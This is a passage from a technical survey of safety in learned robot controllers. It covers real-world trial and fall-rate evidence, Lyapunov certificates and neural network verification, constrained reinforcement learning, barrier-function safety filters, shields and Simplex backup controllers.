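Zeng and Dixit also let the robot choose between the policies. It tried each for short periods and increasingly used the one with the highest reward. On the flat floor and the ramp, it settled on a single policy within about two minutes. On the turf, it ruled out the policy with α = 0.05, which had the highest success rate there, because that policy earned less reward per second. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that choosing by reward does not account for the risk of failure.

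Poddar and colleagues ran ten trials on the H1-2, starting with the robot lying on its back, sitting, kneeling or crouching. It stood up every time, with no adjustment to the controller after simulation. In three trials, however, its joints then began to oscillate rapidly, and the researchers intervened as a precaution. They attribute the oscillation to a remaining difference in damping between the simulator and the robot.

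The robot stood up in all 10 trials but remained standing without an intervention in only 7. The oscillation was brief, and nobody knows whether it would have died out or grown if the researchers had waited. Even a perfect score from ten trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 26%. In simulation, the policy had recovered in 93.4% of 10,000 attempts.

Training had varied the joint damping by 25% in each direction, the joint friction eightfold and the delay fourfold. If Poddar and colleagues are right about the cause, either the real damping lay outside these ranges or the policy worked poorly in part of them. They plan to train the policy to produce smoother actions. This may remove the symptom without closing the gap between the simulation and the real machine, and it would not by itself show that damping was the cause.

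Some controllers never reach a counted trial because they are too unstable to run safely. In *Learning Perceptive Platform Adaptive Locomotion Controllers for Quadrupedal Robots*, Rytz, Ly and Havoutis (2026) compared several policies meant to work on many different four-legged robots. They could not run one of these, an older baseline called MorAL, on their 50 kg ANYmal for this reason. MorAL had trained on variations of a single small robot, and its developers had used it on robots under 30 kg, so its instability on the ANYmal is not evidence that it fails on the kind of robot it was built for.

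This result was partly predictable, because MorAL had also had the lowest success rate on simulated stairs. It was harder to predict the problems of a newer policy in the same comparison, which used a map of the ground ahead and performed competitively in simulation. On the real robot, it sagged and followed speed commands poorly even on a flat floor. Its typical error in forward speed there was 0.16 metres per second, compared with about 0.10 for a policy with no view of the ground. Rytz and colleagues attribute the poor performance to the policy's sensitivity to noise in the map.

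The exclusion of MorAL affects how all such trials should be read. Researchers test a new controller carefully, often with the robot on a rope, and abandon the controller if the robot shakes or stumbles. Published success rates therefore cover only controllers that passed these early tests, and the failure rate among all controllers moved from simulation to a physical robot must be higher than those rates suggest.

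Liao and colleagues reported falls from before their final experiments, which is unusual. The Berkeley Humanoid fell 38 times while they tested and debugged it outdoors: 15 times on unpaved roads, 14 on grass, 6 on stone or brick paths and 3 on a running track. They published the list to show that the 16 kg robot is durable, and in most cases they could restart it within 3 to 5 seconds.

We can't tell from the list which surface is the most dangerous, because it doesn't include how long the robot walked on each. Fifteen falls on unpaved roads could mean that such roads are difficult, or just that most of the testing took place there. The falls also involved unfinished versions of the robot and its software. In the final demonstrations, the robot walked 364 metres around a campus in 10 minutes and climbed a steep trail for more than 5 minutes.

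### Spot in daily use

The record for Spot is much longer, although most of it comes from a controller that used no learning. Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot, reports that Spots have walked more than 250,000 kilometres in total, in factories, mines and a nuclear plant being decommissioned.

Spot's original controller used model predictive control (MPC), which predicts the robot's motion a short time ahead from equations, computes the best actions over that period, and repeats the calculation as new measurements arrive. The controller ran dozens of these calculations in parallel, each with a different pattern of steps, and selected the best with a scoring function, all in less than a millisecond. According to Boston Dynamics, the system averaged hundreds of hours between falls.

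No learned policy contributed to that figure, though advocates of learned control are sometimes tempted to cite it. The company turned to reinforcement learning because the parallel calculations used a lot of computing power, and because changes to the scoring function that prevented one kind of fall could cause others.

The learned policy makes the part of the decision that was hard to program, and the model-based controller still handles the part it does well. The robot no longer needs to run many MPC calculations at once. The policy was trained on more than a million simulated runs with random stairs, floor friction and roughness. Its reward depended on following commands without falling or bumping into things.

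Before release, Boston Dynamics compared the new controller with the old one in hundreds of simulated scenarios, to check that improvements in some had not made it worse in others. It then ran the controller on an internal fleet of robots that together walk more than 2,000 hours a week, on various floors and stairs and in simulated weather. Engineers reproduced falls in the simulator where they could, and added them to the training or the tests.

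Recht describes this cycle of deployment, failure and repair as the software industry's attitude that one can always patch a mistake later. This approach suits a robot that can fall and get up again, but it reveals failures only after they happen, and it is harder to justify for a machine whose first failure may injure someone.

Boston Dynamics says that Spot now falls less often, in its own fleet and at customers' sites, even on very slippery or irregular ground. The company doesn't give a fall rate for the combined system, so readers can't tell whether the improvement is 10% or tenfold. It must have a good estimate, because even if the mean time between falls was 300 hours, the robots in its own fleet would fall about seven times a week in total, and it would be obvious within a month or two if that rate halved.

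Even a precise figure would apply only to the combination of a learned policy and a model-based controller. Boston Dynamics says that this combination largely inherits the model's limitations, and that the company is testing other designs for that reason. The model-based controller may also limit the damage from the policy's bad decisions. If so, the record would provide little evidence about a robot whose joints a network controls directly, like the one that Miller and colleagues made run.

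### Hours of operation and causes of failure

A fall rate is the number of falls divided by the hours of operation. If falls happen independently and at a constant rate, a test of length T without a fall shows with 95% confidence that the mean time between falls is more than about T/3. The Berkeley Humanoid's 10-minute walk without a fall therefore supports a mean of more than about 3.3 minutes. Showing with the same confidence that the mean is more than 300 hours would take about 900 hours without a fall. Boston Dynamics' fleet would accumulate those hours in about three days, but a laboratory running one robot nonstop would need more than five weeks.

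Zeng and Dixit also report how long the Go2 lasted in their trials, which allows a rough estimate of how often it failed. With PPO, the robot lasted an average of 64 seconds on the turf and failed in 45% of runs, or about once every two and a half minutes. With the α = 0.05 policy, it failed about once every eight and a half minutes. These figures can't be compared with Spot's hundreds of hours because the researchers hid obstacles under the turf to make the Go2 stumble. A meaningful comparison would need both robots to walk on the same ground for the same time.

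A robot that stands still for most of its shift accumulates running time without much risk, so distance or number of steps may be a better basis for a fall rate than hours. Some faults may appear only after long use, when joints have worn or motors have become hot. Liao and colleagues say their simulator does not yet model motor heating, and a 10-minute walk may be too short to reveal its effects.

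Failures are also easier to count than to explain. A video of a robot falling cannot show whether its policy chose a bad action, a sensor gave a false reading, a message between computers arrived late, a part broke or an operator made a mistake. The two mechanical breakdowns of the Berkeley Humanoid, for example, came from loose screws and glue. A public accident, like a laboratory fall, is evidence against learned control only if someone has established that a learned controller was running and that its actions caused the failure.

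To separate these causes, engineers need a timestamped log of the sensor readings, the policy's commands and the forces the motors actually produced. They can replay the logged readings through the policy to check whether it issued the correct commands. They can also start the simulator from the last normal state to see whether the simulated machine falls too. If it recovers, the difference between the two runs shows where to look for the missing physics.

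## Stability certificates and formal verification

A stability certificate is a proof that the closed loop returns to its target from every starting state in a given region, including untested ones. Most certificates for neural network controllers use a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere in the region, and falls as the system moves, like the energy of a pendulum with friction.

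Let f(x) be the state that follows x under the controller, with the target at x = 0. A function V is a Lyapunov function on a region if

V(0) = 0

V(x) > 0 and V(f(x)) − V(x) < 0 for every other x in the region

The last inequality is the decrease condition. In continuous time it becomes ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0, where ∇V is the gradient of V and f(x) is the state's rate of change.

### From a decreasing function to a region of attraction

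For the scalar loop with c = 0.9, V = x² is a Lyapunov function, because each step turns x² into 0.81·x², a 19% decrease. If the controller also adds an error of up to 0.01 at each step, the next deviation can be as large as 0.9·|x| + 0.01. This is smaller than |x| only when |x| exceeds 0.1, so V may rise closer to the target. But a state within 0.1 of the target stays within 0.1, because 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.1.

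The decrease condition also detects the slow growth in the loop with c = 1.004, which value learning missed. In that loop, V = x² rises by 0.8% per step, so the check fails at the first state tested.

When the motor's force is limited, V decreases only in part of the state space. For example, the plant x ← 1.1·x + u cannot recover from a deviation above 10 if the magnitude of the force u is at most 1. With a gain of 0.2, V decreases at every nonzero deviation below 10, so the level set V < 100 is the region of attraction.

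With several state variables, the region where V decreases can be larger than the region of attraction. A state may leave the checked region while V is still falling, and nothing is known about what happens outside. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) give the standard solution for discrete time in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*. Their solution uses c\*, the smallest value of V among the states just outside the checked region that the plant could reach in one step. If a state is inside the region and has V below c\*, the next state has a lower V, so it cannot be one of those outside states. The same argument applies at every later step, so the state stays inside and V keeps falling.

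The shape of V determines how much of the checked region this argument covers. Suppose V decreases throughout the square where x₁ and x₂ are between −1 and 1. The largest level set that fits in the square is a circle filling 79% of it if V = x₁² + x₂², but an ellipse filling only 39% if V = x₁² + 4·x₂², even if the controller is the same.

### The learn-and-check loop

No general method constructs a Lyapunov function for a nonlinear plant. Researchers therefore train one neural network as V and another as the controller. Ledesma Martin and Pauli first train the controller to imitate an LQR controller designed for the linearised plant. They then train V for that controller, and finally train both together. The loss at a sampled state is

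max(0, V(f(x)) − V(x) + δ)

where δ is a small safety margin, so the loss is zero wherever V falls by at least δ.

Every ten passes, the program searches for violations. It starts at random states, follows the slope of V(f(x)) − V(x) uphill, and adds to the training data any state where V rises. This search takes little compute but can miss violations, so a verifier examines the whole region after training. If it finds a violating state, the program adds that state to the data and resumes training. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no violations remain.

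Some network designs leave the verifier less to prove. Ledesma Martin and Pauli test one called a PLNet, which computes

V(x) = ½·|G(x) − G(0)|²

where G is a network that can stretch or shrink the distance between two states only by factors between μ and ν. Since μ is above zero, V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere whatever the weights are. Only the decrease condition remains to be verified. The ratio of ν to μ also limits how elongated the level sets can be. In single runs on a pendulum, the certified area was 1,511 with a ratio of 2 and 232 with a ratio of 32.

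### How a verifier proves that no violation exists

A verifier divides the region into cells and computes an upper bound on V(f(x)) − V(x) over each cell. If the bound is negative, the cell contains no violation. Otherwise the verifier splits the cell and tries again. Computing the bounds is called bound propagation, and the repeated splitting is called branch-and-bound.

For the scalar loop with c = 0.9 on the interval from 1 to 2, the next value of V is at most 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 and the present value is at least 1, so V increases by at most 2.24. This bound is correct but too loose to show that V decreases, because it combines the next value at x = 2 with the present value at x = 1. On a cell from a to b, the calculation proves a decrease only if 0.81·b² is below a², so b can be at most about 11% larger than a. Repeatedly halving the cells that fail this test covers the interval with ten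 cells that pass.

Near the target, splitting the state space into cells never finishes, because each cell must be narrow compared with its distance from the target. Better bounds help, but the certificate's decrease tends to zero at the target, and rounding errors eventually exceed it. Verifiers therefore usually exclude a small neighbourhood of the target. The certificate then shows that the state comes close to the target, but may not show that it converges to it.

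Tighter bounds reduce the number of cells needed. In the example, V changes by −0.19·x² per step, which is −0.43 at the midpoint, x = 1.5. The slope of this change is at most 0.76 in magnitude on the interval, so within half a unit of the midpoint the change can be at most 0.38 higher. It therefore stays negative across the whole interval, which can be verified with one cell instead of ten.

The most widely used verifier, α,β-CROWN, bounds each quantity in the network between two linear functions of the input. Unlike fixed limits, these functions reflect the fact that V(x) and V(f(x)) depend on the same state. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) also uses limits on the second and third derivatives. These limits can be calculated because the networks are built to have a known maximum slope.

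Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, choose the cells to fit the network. A network of ReLU units is linear, apart from a constant, within each of many flat-sided regions. The lowest value of V in such a region is at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to prove that V is positive. The gradient of V is constant within the region, so the only nonlinear part of the decrease condition is the plant's dynamics. In one example, a candidate V with eight units divides a square into 16 regions, and the program finds violations in ten of them. *Hyperlyve* reports that the program lists a network's regions over 150 times faster than competing tools.

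### What current methods have certified

Certified training includes the verifier's bounds in the training loss. CT-BaB (Shi, Hsieh and Zhang, 2024) lowers the upper bound on V(f(x)) − V(x) over whole cells of the state space, instead of its value at sampled states. It also splits the cells that are hardest to prove. The networks learn to satisfy the decrease condition in a way that the verifier can confirm.

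Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, aim for larger regions. They use a theorem by Zubov about a particular function W, which is zero at the target, rises towards 1 at the edge of the region of attraction, and equals 1 outside it. One way to construct W is to add up the deviation over the whole future run and squeeze the total into the range from 0 to 1:

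W(x) = tanh(a·∫ |deviation|^p dt)

The plant dx/dt = −x + x³ returns to zero from any start between −1 and 1 and diverges from any start beyond them. With a = 1 and p = 2, W = x²/(2 − x²), which is 0.14 at x = 0.5, 0.68 at x = 0.9, and 1 at x = ±1.

The training program uses the estimate of W to locate the region's current edge and take samples from both sides of it. Random sampling would rarely do this in higher dimensions. On the cart-pole, the final region fills less than 1% of the training domain. The program also enlarges the domain whenever converging runs reach beyond it. A second stage then removes violations with the learn-and-check loop.

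The program simulates only a short stretch of each run, as little as 0.01 seconds, and uses its estimate of W for the rest. This is bootstrapping, and the proofs about value learning give reason to worry about it. A training error is less dangerous here, however, because a wrong W fails verification.

Li and colleagues compared their method with CT-BaB, using five random seeds for each. The table gives the average size of the region, in the units of each plant's state variables. "Search only" means a gradient search found no violations.

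| Plant | State variables | CT-BaB region | Zubov-based region | Check of the Zubov-based region | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 306 | 1,169 | Formal proof | 4 seconds |
| Path tracking, tight input limit | 2 | 12.5 | 73.8 | Formal proof | 4 seconds |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 (one seed of five) | 306 | Formal proof | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | Search only | None for the full region |
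| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | None | 1.2 billion | Simulated runs only | None |

Ratios of volumes exaggerate the improvement in high dimensions. The cart-pole region has 330 times the volume of CT-BaB's, which is equivalent to being about 4.3 times as wide in each of four directions. The 150,000-fold gain on the six-variable quadrotor is equivalent to a factor of about 7 in each direction. No verifier has confirmed the quadrotor region.

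For the same quadrotor, Li and colleagues did prove that the state never leaves a smaller set. The proof took 58 hours and covered only a thin band around the set's edge. It does not rule out the drone circling inside the set forever.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested several forms of V on two plants with two state variables each. After proving the decrease condition in the training region, their program verified one surrounding ring after another, without retraining, until a ring failed. On the pendulum, the PLNet's certified area grew from 132 to 821 on average, compared with 324 for a plain quadratic V. Training and verification together took about four minutes. On the path-tracking task, the less flexible quadratic V certified a larger area than the PLNet, 56 against 24, in half the time.

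The pendulum was also easy to control. With the published parameters, its motor can exert about eight times the maximum torque from gravity, so it can hold the pendulum at any angle. We can't compare these areas directly with those in the table, because the motor limits and other settings may differ.

Most of these controllers were trained to satisfy the decrease condition rather than to maximize reward. They are also small. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's has 177 parameters. The results show that a neural controller can be proved stable, but they don't prove this for a typical controller trained by deep reinforcement learning.

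### Learned certificates without a proof

Some reinforcement learning methods train a Lyapunov function but never verify it. One example is *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control with Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which uses the critic as the Lyapunov function. Its theorem requires the function to decrease on average over the states the policy visits, and the algorithm estimates this average change from recorded steps. The average change can be negative even if the function increases in a small part of the state space. It also covers only the states the policy tends to visit, so it does not establish a region where every starting state is safe.

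Checking more samples only slowly reduces the risk of missing a violation. If violations fill 0.1% of a region, a check of 1,000 random states from that region has a 37% chance of missing all of them.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, cart-pole and six-variable quadrotor controllers trained with only the first stage passed every test on simulated runs, for all five seeds. But the gradient search found violations of the decrease condition in every controller. After the second stage, all five cart-pole controllers passed formal verification.

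A violation doesn't prove that the controller fails, because V can rise briefly on a run that still reaches the target. For the twelve-variable quadrotor, Li and colleagues simulated more than a million runs from inside the estimated region, and all converged. If the starts were independent, the failure rate for such starts is below about 3 in a million with 95% confidence. Longer searches still often found violations, so the learned function isn't a valid certificate. The million runs are good statistical evidence about the simulated drone, and an engineer might reasonably value them more than a proof for a tiny region. They are weak evidence about rare starts that an adversary might choose or an unusual gust might cause.

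### A proof about the model

All these proofs start from equations for the plant, and the physical machine may behave differently, so a certificate doesn't close the sim-to-real gap. In the scalar loop with a gain of 0.7, the certificate V = x² falls by 84% per step, yet the same loop diverges if commands take effect two steps late. The proof is still correct, but its equations leave out the delay. To include it, the designer would have to add the earlier measurements or commands to the state, which makes verification harder.

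One response is to learn a model of the plant from data and track the model's uncertainty. Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues did this in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and a margin of error. Their algorithm starts with a controller known to be safe in a small region. It counts V as decreasing at a state only if V is lower at every next state within the margin. It then experiments only where the plant will remain in the certified level set, and the new data narrow the margins.

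Suppose the model predicts that a scalar loop multiplies the deviation by 0.9, plus or minus 0.2. The factor could be 1.1, so the program cannot certify that the loop is stable. If more data reduce the margin to 0.05, the factor is at most 0.95 and the program can certify it. The certified region can therefore grow as the program learns. In a simulation, the method improved a neural network controller for an inverted pendulum without letting the pendulum fall.

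The guarantee holds with high probability, and only if the plant is as smooth as the statistical model assumes. An unexpected contact or a motor that sticks could break that assumption. The program also checks the decrease condition on a grid of states, and the grid soon becomes too large to check as the number of state variables grows.

Wei and colleagues offer a different reply, a robust certificate. The designer states a limit ε(x) on the size of the disturbance at each state, and V must fall even under the worst disturbance within it:

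∇V·f(x) + |∇V·G|·ε(x) < 0 whenever |x| ≥ r

The matrix G describes how the disturbance enters the plant, and r is the radius of a ball around the target in which V may rise. The state then ends up near the target and stays there, as in the scalar loop with an error of 0.01. Wei and colleagues train and verify such certificates in simulation for six plants, including a cart-pole, a quadrotor and a robot arm.

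Because the limit on the disturbance can depend on the state, it also covers some errors in the model. In the scalar plant with a gain of 0.2, V = x² still decreases if the plant's own factor rises from 1.1 to any value below 1.2, which amounts to a disturbance of less than 0.1·|x|. But someone has to supply the limit. If it is too small, the guarantee doesn't apply to the real machine, and if it is too large, there may be no controller that satisfies the condition.

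### Cost and the number of state variables

The number of cells in a regular grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Verifiers split cells only where they need to, but verification time still rose steeply in Li and colleagues' results, from about 4 seconds with two variables to 21 hours with four. Their verifier was much faster than dReal, an older solver, which took between 2 minutes and 11 hours on the two-variable plants and did not finish on the cart-pole.

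Yarbrough and colleagues prove that verifying a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can always prove quickly that there are none. Faster software will therefore make more plants verifiable, but it will not remove the worst cases.

Some six-variable problems are already easy for the best tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results on 80 questions about a planar quadrotor whose controller and Lyapunov function came from CT-BaB. Each question is whether the Lyapunov condition holds throughout a ring between two levels of V. Two tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, answered all 80 within time limits that averaged less than half a minute per question, proving the condition in 68 cases and finding counterexamples in the other 12.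 Two other tools found 9 and 8 of the counterexamples, but no other tool proved the condition for any ring.

Li and colleagues needed 58 hours for a thin band on the same type of drone, so their problem is clearly harder than the competition's. The competition replaces the drone's equations with a small ReLU network that approximates them, and the whole problem has only 275 parameters and no sines or cosines. Li and colleagues keep the original equations in continuous time, where the verifier has to bound products of gradients and rates of change. A proof about the approximating network also doesn't extend to the drone's equations unless someone has bounded the approximation error.

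The verifier is software and can be wrong. In the competition's main track, the organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for one of the leading tools, one for α,β-CROWN and none for Vibecheck. Not all such errors are false proofs. As a long-term remedy, Ladner and colleagues suggest requiring each tool to output its proof so that others can check it.

The simulated walker in Young and Pugeault's experiments has 18 state variables, far more than the largest systems with formal proofs in this section. Faster verification alone would not be enough, because a walking robot never comes to rest at a target state. A certificate that it returns to one point therefore doesn't describe what it should do. It would need a certificate for a repeating motion, or one that only rules out falling.

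### Repairing a controller that fails verification

A controller that fails verification may still be safe, because loose bounds can also make a proof fail. Retraining may remove one violation and introduce others. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, instead change the controller only where the failed proof shows a problem. Their method addresses safety, meaning that the plant never enters a forbidden set of states, and doesn't prove convergence to a target.

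Blocking the last action before a violation is often too late. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 35 metres from an obstacle, every action leads to a collision. With a control step of half a second, the car was 45 metres away one step earlier and could still stop, so the repair has to make it brake at that point.

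The program, ReachECO, works on controllers that use one fixed action in each cell of a grid over the states. Step by step, it calculates boxes that contain every state the plant could reach. When a box could lead to a forbidden state, the program tries other actions from there. If none is safe, it goes back a step and searches again with a longer horizon. Two repairs may require different actions in the same cell, so it also has to find a compatible set of changes. It then updates those cells and verifies again from the first step that the changes affect.

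Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always stops and that any controller it certifies is safe for the modelled plant. If the procedure tries every available action, it also finds a repair whenever one exists within its approximation of the plant. They repaired unsafe controllers for simulated cruise control, docking and car driving. The repaired controller's safety still depends on a correct model, and the search can report "unknown" for a plant that a less conservative approximation would have shown to be safe.

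## Constraints, safety filters and backup controllers

Designers can verify and repair a policy after training and before use. They can also limit how much unsafe behaviour it may show during training, or add a component that checks every action during use before it reaches the motors.

### Limits on average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning scores each step twice, with a reward and with a cost, such as 1 for a fall. Let R(π) be the expected return of policy π, C(π) its expected total cost and d the limit. Training then has to

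maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

The Lagrangian method puts a price λ on cost and alternates between two updates:

improve π on R(π) − λ·(C(π) − d)

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(C(π) − d))

Here η is a step size. Suppose the limit is 0.1 falls per run and the current policy falls in 30% of runs. With η = 10, each round at that rate raises the penalty for a fall by 2. The penalty keeps rising until it outweighs the reward gained by risking a fall, and it decreases when the fall rate drops below the limit. Because the penalty depends on accumulated past violations, it lags behind the policy, and the fall rate can swing above and below the limit during training. This is a form of integral control, and one variant adds the proportional and derivative terms of a standard PID controller to damp the swings.

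Constrained policy optimisation, introduced in 2017, applies the cost limit d directly to each update instead of adding a weighted cost penalty to the reward. Like TRPO, it restricts how far each update can move the policy. Within that range, it estimates how reward and cost would change and takes the step that gains the most reward while keeping the estimated cost below d. If there is no such step, it takes one that only reduces the cost. The estimates come from samples and are accurate only close to the current policy, so an update can still push the true cost above d.

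Even a policy that meets the limit exactly can fail badly on rare occasions, because the limit applies to an average. Suppose the limit d is 0.1 units of damage per run. One policy does 0.1 units of damage every run, while another does none in 999 runs out of 1,000 and 100 units in the remaining one. Both average 0.1 units per run, so both satisfy the constraint.

The cost function can also fail to reflect how severe a violation is. If each unsafe step adds a cost of 1 and a crash ends the run, a crash adds 1 to the total, while leaning slightly too far for 25 steps adds 25. Discounting at γ = 0.99 also reduces a cost at step 300 to about 5% of its original value.

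A limit on the worst runs, like the one Zeng and Dixit used, distinguishes the two policies better. Over the worst 5% of runs, the first policy still has an average cost of 0.1, while the second has an average cost of 2. But a training program can only count failures that occur during training, and a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of not appearing in a batch of 100.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classes these methods as soft constraints. The policy can try any action and usually becomes safer with experience, but there is no proof that a particular run will be safe. The same is true of Young and Pugeault's penalty on trajectory separation. The main advantage of soft constraints is that they need no model of the plant. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues,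 2026) objects that the policy has to violate the constraint to learn it, which may be unacceptable on a physical machine.

Soft constraints can still prevent most failures. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained policies to steer a simulated robot past obstacles to a goal. The policy trained with the ordinary reward failed in 48.6% of 1,000 test environments, while the one trained with an added penalty for unsafe velocities near obstacles failed in 8.1%. The ordinary reward did little to discourage collisions, since it deducted 1 point for a collision and added up to 20 points for each step towards the goal. The added penalty had a fixed weight, so these figures are not failure rates for the Lagrangian method or constrained policy optimisation.

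### Control barrier functions

A safety filter lets safe actions through and changes unsafe ones. Many filters use a control barrier function h, which is non-negative on safe states and negative elsewhere. At each step, the filter picks the action nearest to the proposed one that satisfies

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α)·h(state)

where α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a robot is at position 0.9, there is a wall at 1, and each action is added to the position. With h = 1 − position, h is now 0.1. For α = 0.2 the next h must be at least 0.08, so the robot may move no further than 0.92. If the policy proposes a step of 0.05, the filter cuts it to 0.02. If the policy keeps pushing, the gap shrinks by 20% at each step and never reaches zero. A larger α lets the robot approach faster, and α = 1 lets it go to the wall in one step.

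For h to be a valid barrier function, every safe state must have at least one action that satisfies the condition. Momentum makes this harder. Suppose the robot is moving at 0.05 per step and an action can change its velocity by at most 0.01 per step. From position 0.9, the robot will reach 0.95 after one step whatever the filter does. Even under full braking, it then moves to 0.99 and 1.02, so it hits the wall. The distance to the wall is therefore no longer a valid barrier function. A valid one has to subtract the stopping distance, which here is 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.15.

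A barrier function keeps the plant inside a set but doesn't show that it returns to a target, as a Lyapunov function does. In the scalar loop from the first section, with a growth factor of 1.05 and an added filter with h = 1 − |x| and α = 0.2, a deviation of 0.01 grows freely for about 90 steps, until it passes 0.8. The filter then starts to intervene, and the deviation slowly approaches 1. This stops the divergence but leaves the plant at the edge of the safe set, where it has the least margin for error.

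### Shields and predictive filters

Shielding uses a formal rule to decide which actions to block. Designers often write the rule in temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "never leave the track" or "after a stop signal, wait three steps". A program uses the rule and a simplified model of the plant to compute the permitted actions in advance.

For example, a cart moves along a track of five cells with a drop after the fifth. Its speed is 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. Each action changes the speed by at most 1, and the cart then moves at the new speed. The program marks every state beyond the track as unsafe. It then marks every state from which all actions lead to a marked state, and repeats this until there are no new states to mark. It marks cell 5 at speed 2, because even after braking to speed 1 the cart goes over the edge. From cell 3 at speed 2, keeping the same speed leads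 to that state, so the shield blocks it even though the cart would still be on the track. The shield allows braking, because it leads to cell 4 at speed 1, where the cart can stop.

Krasowski and colleagues describe an early version of shielding in which the policy ranks several actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one, or a random safe action if none of the ranked actions is safe. A continuous plant first needs a discrete model that includes everything the plant might do, which is impractical with many state variables. The computation also grows exponentially with the length of the formula that defines safe behavior.

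A predictive safety filter makes its plan while the machine runs:

1. It predicts the states to which the proposed action could lead, allowing for disturbances up to a stated size.
2. It searches for further actions that keep all the predicted states safe and end in a set where a known controller can stay indefinitely.
3. If it finds such a plan, it applies the proposed action and stores the plan.
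4. Otherwise, it applies the nearest action that does have a safe continuation. If the search fails, it takes the next action from the stored plan.

The stored plan protects the machine when the search fails. Suppose the robot with momentum is at 0.75 with a velocity of 0.06, and the policy proposes no change. After one step it would be at 0.81 and need another 0.21 to stop, which would take it past the wall to 1.02. The filter therefore searches for the gentlest braking that avoids the wall, which is 0.0033 in this step followed by full braking.

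Predictive filters do not need a barrier function for the whole state space, but they must solve an optimisation problem at every step. Krasowski and colleagues note that on fast machines, filters with guarantees are often limited to linear models, and that moving obstacles are hard to include.

### Switching to a simple controller

The Simplex architecture switches to a backup controller when the plant gets into difficulty. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller, which may be trained by reinforcement learning; a high-assurance backup that can stabilise the plant; and a decision module that chooses between them. Only the backup and the rule for switching to it have to be verified, not the network.

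In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built such a system for a Furuta pendulum, a pole at the end of a motor-driven rotating arm. A network with 769 parameters balances the pole, and the backup is a linear controller. The network was trained with an evolutionary algorithm instead of a gradient-based method, but this does not affect the switching rule.

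The rule uses a quadratic function of the state, V(x) = xᵀPx, with the matrix P chosen so that V < 1 is the largest ellipsoid that could be fitted inside the backup's region of attraction. When V reaches 1, the backup takes over. It returns control to the network only when V falls below 0.1, which is about a third of the way from the target to the edge. Without this gap, the two controllers might alternate rapidly at the boundary. In a recorded test, a strong push sent the pendulum towards instability while the network was in control. The backup took over and brought the pendulum back, and then the network resumed control.

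Strictly, the rule should use the state one step ahead. Take the plant x ← 1.1·x + u with a force of at most 1, which can recover from any deviation below 10. At 9.9 the backup could still recover, but if the network pushes the wrong way with full force, the next deviation is 11.89 and the backup can no longer bring it back. If the monitor switches to the backup once the deviation exceeds 8, the network's worst push can only take it to 9.8, from which the backup can recover.

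Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction because computing time was limited. They relied on the ellipsoid being much smaller than the true region, and saw no failure from the omission in extensive experiments. They also simulated the backup from points on the ellipsoid's boundary, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and it recovered every time. They acknowledge that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

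The same system guards against late commands from the network. The network runs under Linux, whose timing is unpredictable, while the monitor and backup run in an isolated part of the same computer. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest complete cycle took 3.976 of the available 4 milliseconds. Because this margin is so small, the monitor also checks whether a new command has arrived. A filter that only examines the network's commands would have nothing to examine if the network stopped responding.

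For a rover in a corridor, Nesti and colleagues replaced the region of attraction with safety zones based on measured distances to obstacles. These zones are easier to define than a region of attraction when no equations describe everything the vehicle may meet, but how well they work depends on the distances the designer chooses.

### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways to enforce safety during training. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, either random or from a backup controller. Projection uses the nearest safe action, as a barrier-function filter does. Masking lets the policy choose only from safe actions. They tested all three on a pendulum and on a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with five learning algorithms and ten seeds for each. For each plant, they had computed a set of states where some action can always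 keep the plant inside the set, despite disturbances of limited size.

None of the protected runs violated the safety rule. The unprotected algorithms continued to violate it even after their rewards had levelled off. Random replacement earned the highest reward on average and intervened much less often than projection. With a penalty for each intervention, replacement and projection both earned more reward on the quadrotor than the average unprotected policy.

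Replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one trains a better policy than projection, which substitutes the safe action closest to the policy's original action. Projection tends to leave the plant near the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remain for the next step, and small numerical errors can then leave the filter with no solution. Krasowski and colleagues therefore advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller. Their evidence comes from two stabilisation tasks, where moving inwards from the edge is nearly always good, but in a race through a narrow gap the best path may follow the edge.

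Projection also hides information from the learning algorithm. In the wall example, the filter turns proposed steps of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.5 into the same step of 0.02. All three earn the same reward, so the policy gets no signal that 0.5 is worse than 0.03. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. Action aliasing alone cannot explain why projection did worse than replacement, because a replacement that ignores the proposed action also gives all unsafe actions the same expected result.

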